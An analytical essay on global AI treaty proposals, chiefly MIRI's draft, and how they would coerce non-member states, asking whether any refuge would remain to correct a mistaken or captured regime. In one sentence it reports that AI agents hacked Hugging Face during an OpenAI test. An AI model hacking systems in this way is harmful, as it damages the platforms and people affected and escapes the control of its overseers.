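# Enforcing a Global AI Regime on States That Never Joined: Would Any Refuge Remain?

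## The question, the proposals and the rule of consent

A global AI regime is an agreement among states, with a body to run it, that sets binding rules on advanced AI and aims to cover the whole world. No such regime exists. Researchers have drafted several, mostly because they fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks), and any draft has to address the states that decline to join. Some drafts would let members enforce the rules on those states. One objection, separate from whether this would be fair, is that if the rules turn out to be wrong, or the wrong people end up in charge of them, a regime enforced in every country may leave nobody able to correct the problem.

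Suppose most large economies have agreed that nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and developers measure the size of a training run by the total.) A mid-sized state that never signed the agreement begins a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It has a stockpile of chips and cheap electricity, and its government sees the limit as a way for rich countries to keep poorer ones behind. On ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at about 40 percent of their rated speed, the run takes roughly a month. The coalition asks the state to stop, and the government replies that it never agreed to the limit. The coalition then cuts off chip sales, freezes the state's assets and finally warns that it will destroy the data centre if the run continues.

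The limit in this example comes from a model treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty lists much the same escalating responses, up to targeted military action. The coalition acts because it believes that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. The state in the example is a non-member, meaning a state that never joined the regime or has lawfully left it. Coercion of non-members means everything the coalition does to make such states comply, from the chip embargo to the threatened strike.

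Supporters of a ban expect holdouts to be rare. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments which understood the danger would have little reason to break a treaty, because "they don't want to die either." It then considers a leader who does not understand the danger and whose country is surrounded by an alliance of powers that do. But a government could understand the danger and still stay out. *Treaty-Following AI*, a work of legal scholarship, lists several obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, including intrusive monitoring and the difficulty of making states keep their promises to share AI's benefits. A state that expects to be inspected but not to receive those benefits might well decline to sign.

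The proposals also differ in how much a holdout would weaken them. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay in favour of halting AI development short of superintelligence, sketches a scheme to keep all the specialised chips that train and run large models in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. A single country with its own unsupervised chips would undermine that plan. The forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder design, which would regulate development above a threshold of compute (the processing that chips do). A network of national AI safety institutes would audit projects and could pause any whose risks were unacceptable. The post names the United States and China as countries that would have to join for the treaty to be effective. Such a treaty could perhaps work with a few small states outside it, at least until training a dangerous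 model became cheap.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are a long way from either design. One binding international treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, but it falls well short of a global regime, and China is absent from it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls the treaty a milestone but finds that its exemptions concerning national security uses and the regulation of private companies will probably weaken it. The most capable models come from private companies, and the uses that worry governments most are often military, so those exemptions exclude much of what a global regime would be meant to regulate.

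Diplomacy sped up in September 2026. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. On 21 September, the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). (Frontier models are the most capable at any given time.) The call asks companies for safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks United Nations member states to explore creating a new institution that would write standards, make it possible to verify that developers follow them, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

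Convening states is much weaker than compelling them. The Call sets no limit on training, includes no penalty and does not mention countries that stay away. It commits its signatories only to look into building the institution.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at the launch, according to the Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and on 24 September Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, counted 22. The Call remains open to other leaders. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI by a wide margin, had not signed. Aguirre reports that President Trump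 told the General Assembly that same week that the United States rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The day after Trump's speech, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

On 9 November six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada's office published. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of evaluation results. They also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so each government still decides which standards apply in its own country.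 Three days later Britain and Norway issued a *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI security and international governance. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) covered a Council session on 24 November about AI and drones in war, where the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future."

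None of this obliges an outsider to do anything. Every state is still in roughly the same position as the holdout in the example, free to set its own rules on training large models. Evidence about what coercion would do therefore has to come from draft texts and from older regimes in other fields.

### What the law says about a state that never signed

A holdout state is legally correct when it replies that it promised nothing. Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies how treaties work, provides that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, the outside state must accept the obligation expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can also become customary law, which binds states generally, but this is slower because enough states must first follow the rule in the belief that they are obliged to. Even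 then, on the usual view, a state that objected persistently while the custom was forming stays exempt.

So the coalition cannot create a duty for the holdout by signing a treaty with other states, but it can still put pressure on the holdout. States are mostly free to choose their trading partners, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. A coalition that refuses to sell chips to the holdout is probably within its rights, even if the holdout has broken no obligation. Because nearly all the most advanced AI chips pass through a handful of firms, a coalition could shut a non-member out of frontier AI while fully respecting the rule of consent.

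Bombing the data centre is another matter. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against any state, and the Charter recognises two exceptions, self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. Article 51 ties self-defence to an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is a poor fit even for that wider reading. It is not an attack, the model may turn out to be harmless, and the government that ordered it may intend no harm at all. The closest precedent is discouraging for the coalition. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called the raid self-defence against a future nuclear weapon, and the Security Council condemned it unanimously. (The condemnation did not rebuild the reactor, and a coalition that is frightened enough may accept the censure.)

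Lawyers have begun to address dangerous AI, including in two articles in Just Security. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If Martin and Kelly are right, the case for force is somewhat narrower, because a non-member willing to admit auditors could show what it was training before anyone acted on suspicion.

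*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the blog Future of Citizenship, is about the international law on using force to stop rogue AI. The Latin maxim in the title means that agreements must be kept, so it gives the coalition little help against a state that made no agreement. A rogue AI that has escaped its makers and is already wrecking other countries' networks looks more like an armed attack than a forbidden training run does. In both cases, though, the servers are on some state's territory, and a missile aimed at them is a use of force against that state.

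The Security Council's powers are a large exception to the rule of consent. Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII, the Council can declare something a threat to international peace and then order sanctions or authorise force. It usually does this in response to a particular crisis, but Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, was closer to a law. It requires every state to refrain from helping non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to enact and enforce domestic laws against such groups. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan even though they had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Several governments, including India's, complained that the Council was legislating for the world.

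Strictly speaking, even this rests on consent, which a state gives in advance when it joins the UN. The distinction makes almost no practical difference to the holdout, because nearly every country is a UN member and none can realistically leave in order to train a model. If the Council declared training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP a threat to peace, the holdout would have the same duty as the coalition, even without having signed the coalition's agreement.

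But each of the Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto such a resolution, so the Council could never bind China or the United States against its will. Any of the five can also block a vote to lift a Chapter VII measure, and a measure without an end date stays in force until the Council lifts it. An AI rule made law this way would be hard to adopt and possibly harder to remove. Anyone worried about correcting mistakes has at least as much reason to worry about the difficulty of removing a rule as about the difficulty of adopting one.

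### The argument

A regime is correctable if people can notice its mistakes, and can then change its rules and its rulers at bearable cost. A regime that only a world war could reform would fail this test, and so would one whose errors stayed invisible because nobody was allowed to try anything else. The argument that coercion of non-members destroys correctability has four steps:

1. The regime enforces its rules on non-members.
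2. So no jurisdiction lies outside its reach.
3. People correct a regime's mistakes, and end its capture, mainly with help from outside.
4. So mistakes and capture become permanent.

Capture means that a faction, a state or a small group gains lasting control of the regime and uses it for its own ends. The refuge that disappears at step 2 is a jurisdiction where the regime's rules do not apply in practice and which can keep them from applying.

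The holdout from the opening example shows how the steps connect. Suppose the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far too low, and models ten times larger would have been safe and sped up the search for new medicines. If the holdout is free to finish its training run, the world may find this out. If the coalition wrecks the data centre first, its members will have no example of a safe larger model to weigh against their original fears. If a clique has meanwhile taken over the body that runs the regime, it has a strong reason to keep the limit, and its opponents have no country from which to organise against it.

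Every step is open to dispute. Premise 1 is true of only some proposals, and even where a treaty permits its members to coerce outsiders, they may not do so. Step 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone, because enforcement may not extend to a nuclear-armed state, and because a regime that governs the training of AI models leaves a country's courts, newspapers and elections alone. The argument depends most on premise 3, a claim about history and politics. Its critics can point to how institutions reform from within, through votes, review conferences, leaks and members' threats to leave. Step 4 then moves from "mainly" to "permanent", but if outside help is only the main source of correction, losing it might make correction slow and difficult without making it impossible.

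A defender of coercion could also accept all four steps and still support coercion. If one exempt state could destroy everyone, a regime that nobody can ever correct might be the better choice.

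## How a regime would enforce its rules on non-members

The first step of the argument, enforcement on non-members, is easiest to examine in MIRI's model treaty (the MIRI draft), which provides for nearly every kind of coercion. The older of its two versions, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (September 2025), is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published that November, contains the revised version. The powers over non-members are almost identical in the two versions, but different states control them.

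In the November text, an Executive Council governs the coalition. Its initial members are the United States and China, and both must agree before it acts. The Council appoints a Director-General to lead the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, proposes technical definitions and classifies research. Either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Non-members have no say in either body.

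### Chips and chip-making machines

The mildest measure is an embargo on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Article VI forbids members to sell or transfer either without the Technical Body's authorisation, with a presumption of denial for any sale to a non-member. The embargo applies to every state outside the agreement, whatever it trains, so no accusation is needed.

Article VI also covers ordinary chips. Members need authorisation to sell a non-member any "advanced computer chip", which Article II defines as one made on a 28-nanometre process or better. Manufacturers reached that level around 2011, so the definition covers the processors in most phones and laptops. Denial is not presumed for these sales, but on a literal reading, a phone factory in a non-member state could buy such chips from members only with the Technical Body's permission.

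The embargo works slowly. The holdout with ten thousand H100s would keep them and could finish its month-long run before the lack of new chips mattered. But Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip is useful for a few years, and MIRI, in a post about non-members, expects their stocks to dwindle as chips wear out and become obsolete. A non-member could still rent chips in member states, under the same training limits as everyone else. The coalition could ban such rentals and access to members' AI models, according to the commentary on Article VI, but the draft bans neither.

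Article I is harsher than an embargo because it allows only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The commentary on Article VI counts "the ability to manufacture and possess chips without a protective response" among the benefits of joining. A non-member might therefore face a protective response for stockpiling chips, even before it trains anything on them.

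### Trade, money and travel

Import bans on AI services appear in MIRI's post but in no article of the treaty, so presumably each importing government would decide on its own. The bans would cover services from non-members regardless of danger, so even a harmless translation app would lose its foreign customers. The post's reasoning is that firms that escape the coalition's safety rules could undercut firms that follow them, and the firms that lost business would then lobby their governments against joining.

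Article XII lists trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans as steps that should normally come before force. Any member can impose them, much as states can now. The Executive Council can also call for sanctions under Article XI once it has found a violation. In the treaty text, these measures are responses to suspected work on superintelligence or a breach of the rules.

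MIRI's post also recommends sanctions and visa bans as a way to get countries to join. It describes membership as vital for countries with very large numbers of advanced chips, and recommends these measures if trade and access to technology do not persuade them. A chip-rich state could therefore face sanctions for staying out, even if it never trained a model above the limit. The harm could be considerable, since most such states depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

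Sanctions do not always work, as Scher and colleagues concede. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured United Nations sanctions and kept building nuclear weapons.

### Rules that follow researchers abroad

A coalition can embargo machines more easily than knowledge. Article VIII therefore forbids members to assist, encourage or share banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban can cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient chips. A division of the Technical Body decides which research is banned and which only needs monitoring. Each member sets its own penalties under Article IX.

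The article addresses governments, but MIRI's post describes obligations that "travel with people and organizations". An engineer from a member state could not lawfully join a banned project anywhere. According to the post, people doing such work need to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a non-member. The post does not limit that warning to members' own citizens, so researchers from non-members might also avoid connecting flights through coalition countries.

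The regime could deny the target state expertise, which is scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The draft provides for interviewing people who used to do restricted research and monitoring their employment. The September text also included their "whereabouts", but the November text drops that word. MIRI's post also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly because this would make them more expensive for a non-member to hire. A footnote in both versions suggests exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could become a crime against humanity.

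### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft authorises the most severe measures, termed Protective Action, against both members and non-members. These include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, and military attacks on AI hardware. Any member may take such action alone and without prior approval, though the Executive Council reviews whether it was necessary and proportionate. A member does, however, need the agreement of both the United States and China to have a suspicious site inspected.

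A member may act only if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence, or imminently intends to. The draft does not define credible evidence or name anyone to assess it beforehand, so the state that wants to attack also decides whether it has enough.

The aim of building superintelligence is hard to prove. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no government is likely to announce that it is building that. So under Article II, an AI project that lacks the Technical Body's authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A coalition member would need evidence that the holdout was running, or about to run, 10²⁵ FLOP of training, but not evidence of what the model could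 do or what the government wanted it for. Chip sales and satellite images of the data centre's heat might help provide that evidence. The presumption could apply even to a holdout training a model to find new medicines. The Technical Body can exempt medical projects, but the draft gives non-members no procedure for requesting an exemption or rebutting the presumption.

The presumption may also start well below 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Article IV, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, which a non-member would hardly ever have. The wording leaves open whether running without that approval violates the limits in Article IV. If it does, the presumption could apply from 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s can reach in about a week. The Director-General can also tighten the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days, so a run could begin under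 the limit and end over it.

Article XII cannot bind a non-member, but it isolates one because members promise not to regard a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression and not to retaliate for it. Under Article I, each member must also "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-member states. According to MIRI's summary, members have no duty to enforce the ban on outsiders. A reluctant member can therefore decline to take part, but it cannot protect the target, and closing its airspace to bombers on their way to the target might count as impeding them.

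A non-member targeted by the regime has little recourse within it. Article XI allows any member to complain that another has misused Protective Actions, but a non-member would have to find a member willing to complain on its behalf. The article permits force only as a last resort, and the force must be proportionate and may not serve conquest. But the requirement to try sanctions and diplomacy first does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could easily include a training run that takes a month.

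Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Iran and Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons without anyone destroying their programmes. The draft would therefore give states more power over outsiders than they have tended to use in the nuclear case. Scher and colleagues would answer that a single superintelligence is as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so allowing even one outsider to build it would be unacceptable.

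### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw under Article XV if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms control treaties, and gives twelve months' notice. During that year, it must help the coalition certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must make all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment permanently inoperable, or place them under control that the Executive Council approves. A cluster is large if it exceeds the equivalent of sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After withdrawing, the state is subject to the embargo and still liable to Protective Actions.

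Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires ninety days' notice of withdrawal, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year's. Scher and colleagues defend the conditions by arguing that if one state left to race for superintelligence, others could follow.

Joining is partly irreversible, because a state that joins and then leaves gives up its chips, while one that never joined keeps those it already has unless somebody attacks them. The November text goes further by allowing chips to contain remote switches, which the Executive Council could use to disable them if it could not verify compliance. Its commentary also suggests stronger barriers for governments that want them, such as hardware locks that need regular approval from several members, or placing important data centres in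 third countries that could confiscate them if a member withdrew.

Under Article XV, members can leave, but they cannot run a different AI policy afterwards. Dissatisfied members therefore cannot threaten to leave and do things differently, as they can in many organisations. This may matter more to the argument about refuges than the air strikes do.

### Who holds these powers in the two versions

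The September text created an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member had a vote. In the November text, the United States and China hold most of that authority.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room to add others |
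| How the Council decides | Usually by majority, one vote each | By consensus |
| Assembly of all members | Elects Council members and sets overall policy | None, apart from a review conference every three years |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Needs a majority of the Council | Needs American and Chinese agreement |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Thirty days' silence from the agency counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
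| Review of Protective Actions | By the Council, which reports to the assembly | By the Council |

The change matters most if a powerful member abuses Article XII. In the September version, a majority of the Council could rule that an American strike on a non-member had been unnecessary, and the five permanent members had no veto. In the November version, such a ruling seems to require consensus, so the United States would have to vote to condemn itself. Scher and colleagues explain that their Council reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve the changes. They are probably right that changes would be faster, but this design also leaves a non-member in dispute with either power with no neutral majority to appeal to.

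The November text is milder on research. It restricts only work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, while the September version restricted research into any form of AI beyond machine learning.

### What other designs do to outsiders

The MIRI draft describes a regime that bans everyone, including members, from training AI above the limit. Other proposals let some states build more advanced AI, and they differ in what the other states would lose.

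Certification regimes rely on trade restrictions to enforce their rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than firms or AI projects, for their oversight of AI. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used anywhere in the goods' supply chains. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries, and the organisation might require both policies as a condition of certification. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, cites the world's civil aviation and maritime organisations as models. In aviation, for example, when the United States judges that a country's aviation authority falls short of international standards, that country's airlines cannot add flights to American airports.

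Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of such proposals, report that Trager and colleagues suggest starting regulation at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same number above which the MIRI draft forbids training. Under the Trager plan, an uncertified country with the chips could carry out the holdout's run of 10²⁵ FLOP and show everyone the result, but it would lose exports. Those losses could become very large as firms use AI to design and ship more of their products, because the import ban might eventually cover most of what a country sells. The plan could also oblige every certified state to take part, whereas the MIRI draft leaves sanctions to each member's discretion.

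*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a narrower Secure Chips Agreement. Just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not meet international safeguards, members of this agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with an international AI agency's standards. The plan is meant to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with lax rules. An excluded state could regain access by coming into compliance. Belfield cites an estimate that the controls would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips, a tiny fraction of what the MIRI draft's 28-nanometre rule covers. But Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, in which case the largest outsider would be China, a nuclear power with its own chip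 industry.

A monopoly regime reserves the most advanced AI for one joint project. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Tolga Bilge in which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a similar plan by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, a Multinational AGI Consortium would take over development above 10²⁴ FLOP. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that monitoring would be less invasive under a monopoly than under verified limits on everyone's AI, though a monopoly might erode national sovereignty.

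A monopoly threatens an outsider more than a ban does, even if the outsider faces the same prohibition. States that enforce a ban must also obey its limit. Under a monopoly, the enforcers' AI keeps improving while the outsider's does not, so a government that could resist at first might be unable to ten years later. A ban could also turn into a monopoly. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions they propose, and by then the coalition would already have its powers over non-members.

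States can sabotage a rival's AI project without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covertly degrading a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Each rival would decide for itself when a project had become threatening enough, with no agreed FLOP limit and no council to review the decision. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, it recommends clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what those data centres are doing. For "rogue actors", which include small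 pariah states, it proposes chip controls.

This kind of deterrence might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learn to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a frightened superpower might attack the holdout's data centre with or without a treaty, so a regime would not be the source of all the coercion its critics fear. Without a treaty, however, the holdout could still hope to buy chips from one superpower after alarming the other. Scher and colleagues note that an agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do, but they state it partly to strengthen deterrence.

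## What a refuge does for people living under the regime

Suppose the holdout withstands all this pressure. It keeps its ten thousand chips, finishes its training run and goes on ignoring the limit. People in coalition countries still have to obey the limit, so it is not obvious what they gain.

How a holdout affects people living under the regime depends on whether it is a refuge, meaning a state that can keep the regime's rules out. A country that could not keep inspectors out is not a refuge, even if they have not yet come or the coalition spares it as a favour.

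A refuge can do four things for people elsewhere. It can shelter those who flee, such as a researcher a member state wants to arrest. It can serve as an example by trying a different rule where others can watch the results. It can hold enough power to resist the regime or help its opponents. And its existence can restrain rulers elsewhere, who know that if they govern badly, people and capital may leave.

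Few places do all four. Cuba has lived under an American embargo since the early 1960s, and in 1984 it gave asylum to Assata Shakur, who had escaped from a New Jersey prison. A country like that could also take in fugitive AI researchers, but with few chips it could not train a large model to test whether the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was too low. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very hard to coerce, but hardly anyone flees there, and few outsiders would believe its government's account of an AI experiment. A small, open democracy with one good data centre could publish everything it learned, but it could offer opponents of a captured regime little more than visas.

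What people need from a refuge also depends on what has gone wrong. If the regime's limit is a mistake, they need an example of a model that exceeds it and runs safely abroad, preferably in a country whose results they trust. If a clique has taken over the regime, such an example helps much less, and the clique's opponents need shelter and probably a powerful ally.

### Withdrawal, secession and neutrality

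The MIRI draft gives states a legal right to withdraw, but this right is not enough to create a refuge, because a state that used it would end up without large chip clusters and still open to attack. A state with no right to leave might nevertheless be too strong for anyone to make it comply.

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, distinguishes secession from emigration because secessionists break off from a larger group without physically moving. A province that seceded from a coalition country would probably begin its independence as a non-member, with the chip embargo already in force against it, so its new government would still have to deal with the regime.

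Neutrality is a policy of staying out of other countries' wars, so a neutral state could obey every rule of an AI regime and hand over every fugitive. Switzerland was neutral in the Second World War and still turned back thousands of Jewish refugees at its border. Today it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as nearly every country does.

### An empire that filled the world

The best-known description of a world without refuge is in Edward Gibbon's *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776). Its third chapter, *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*, compares the victims of a Roman emperor with those of a tyrant in eighteenth-century Europe. The modern victim could cross a border and find "a secure refuge, a new fortune adequate to his merit", the freedom to complain and perhaps a means of revenge. The Roman victim could not, because the empire "filled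 the world". Once one person controlled it, "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies." (By "safe" Gibbon means secure, as a jailer would.)

Gibbon wrote that a fugitive beyond the Roman Empire's frontiers would find ocean, desert, hostile tribes with an unknown language, and dependent kings who would gladly return him to win the emperor's protection. Those kings are the closest parallel to a small non-member state that depends on trade with the coalition. Such a state might arrest a wanted researcher as soon as the coalition asked, even though no treaty obliged it to.

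In the same passage, Gibbon says that a modern tyrant would feel "a gentle restraint" from the example of other rulers, the fear of censure, the advice of allies and the dread of enemies. He therefore recognizes all four functions, but treats them as a single benefit of living among many states.

In the chapter that compares the empire to a prison, Gibbon also calls the years from the death of Domitian in AD 96 to the accession of Commodus in 180 the happiest and most prosperous in human history. But he adds that this happiness depended on the character of one man, and that the senate and the laws "could never correct the vices" of the emperor. Conspirators or rebel armies did remove at least four of the six early emperors he condemns by name (Caligula, Nero, Vitellius and Domitian), without foreign help. Each time, another emperor took over with the same powers. This evidence suggests that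 people with no refuge can sometimes get rid of a bad ruler, but may find it much harder to change the system that produced the ruler.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant also prefers separate states to a universal monarchy, but for a different reason. He thought that independent states live in a condition of war unless a federation keeps them from fighting, but that this was still better than one power absorbing all the others. Laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, he argued, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. If Kant was right, a world state would be terrible but would not last, which counts against the idea that its mistakes would be permanent. His argument may be out of date, however, because governments can now watch their provinces by satellite.

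A coalition could also quote Kant. In a note in the essay, he argues that a neighbour who shares no common law with me threatens me merely by being in that condition, so I may compel the neighbour either to join me under a civil law or to move away. But Kant had mainly individuals in mind, and elsewhere in the essay he denies that states may force one another into a common constitution, since each already has a lawful one of its own. Moving away would also be of little use here, because no distance would remove the threat if the coalition's fears about superintelligence are correct.

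### Leaving and complaining

The economist Hirschman divided people's responses to a failing organisation into exit (leaving) and voice (staying and complaining in the hope of improving it). Both help explain how refuges restrain rulers.

Several eighteenth-century writers whom Hirschman quotes hoped that exit, the ability to leave a country or move wealth out of it, would restrain rulers. Montesquieu admired the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without leaving a trace. He thought that rulers could therefore no longer profit from sudden seizures and had to govern more wisely than they had intended. Adam Smith noticed that owners of capital would leave a country that taxed them too intrusively. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot wrote that the asylum America offered would "oblige the European Governments to be just and enlightened."

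In AI, the movable property includes a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy can send them across a border, and researchers can move too. Belfield's chip agreement is meant to prevent "compute havens", which are close to what Montesquieu hoped for.

But rulers who fear exit may also abandon good policies. Hirschman points out that capital often flees when a government tries to tax the very rich or spread the gains of growth more fairly, and that the threat alone can make such reforms more costly. An AI haven could have the same effect. If developers could move there, the regime's members would be under as much pressure to raise a sound limit as a foolish one.

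People who cannot leave a country can have more reason to try to change it. Hirschman argues that owners of capital in the largest capitalist countries felt they had nowhere else to go, so they put their effort into persuading the public and accepted some reforms. Poorer countries, whose rich could move their money out, had more trouble reforming. Hirschman admits that this simple model fails to explain a group of small, successful welfare states. Still, an AI company that could not relocate would have a strong reason to campaign for better rules at home, and probably the money to do it.

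A refuge can even help the rulers whom people are fleeing, because it draws away their opponents. Many socialists, anarchists and reformers emigrated from Europe in the nineteenth century, and Hirschman cites a study of Italy before the First World War which found fewer socialist votes where more people had emigrated. Authoritarian governments have often deported their opponents for this reason. A captured AI regime might be content to let its most determined critics move to an embargoed island.

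When people leave for a refuge next door, a government that feels threatened may improve its policies or fortify its border. In the late 1950s about 15 of every 1,000 Irish residents emigrated each year, mostly to Britain, and in 1958 Ireland adopted a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. East Germany was also losing large numbers of people, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall. The *No escape from World Government* post from the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, argues that only the potential for people and capital to leave prevents governments from being more tyrannical. East Germany fits this claim poorly, because its government responded to the threat of departures by stopping people from leaving.

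Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, describes how mass flight to the West and growing demonstrations in the cities together brought down the East German government in 1989, despite the wall. Until then, Hirschman and others had mostly treated exit (leaving) and voice (protest) as alternatives, with more of one meaning less of the other. Refuge therefore seems able to weaken an opposition for decades and then help it win, and Hirschman's theory did not predict when that change would come.

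### The case against world government

In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2017) opposes world government because people could not escape it, though he favours nearly open borders and dislikes nationalism. One ballot almost never decides an election, but moving, which Somin calls foot voting, does change the laws a person lives under, so people have good reason to inform themselves before they decide. If a world government became oppressive or merely incompetent, "there will be nowhere else to go."

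A world government would also have no rivals to learn from. Somin credits the example of the West with a large part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and suggests that the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged others in Latin America. Foreign armies, meanwhile, destroyed Nazi Germany. (The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Somin cites, has also argued that outside examples weaken totalitarian rule.)

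To show how risks accumulate, Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and puts the danger over a century at 37 percent. That figure is actually the chance that the democracy survives, since 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.37. The chance of dictatorship is about 63 percent. A later version for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, repeats the error. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but the correct figure strengthens Somin's point.

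Somin concedes that a world government could be federal, which would leave room for local experiments, but doubts that the limits on central power would survive a crisis. Somin also concedes that a world government might let people move more freely, because it could abolish the border controls that now stop most of them.

An AI regime would remove much less refuge than a world government would. People could still leave a repressive member state for a freer one, and some 190 governments would still run their own courts, schools and tax systems. A journalist in danger for criticising the regime could look for a member state that protected journalists, but an engineer who wanted to legally train a model larger than the regime allowed would have no such choice. Somin would reply that strong international bodies can grow into a world state in all but name. That is possible, but it is a prediction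 about how the regime would develop, and it does not follow from a limit on training.

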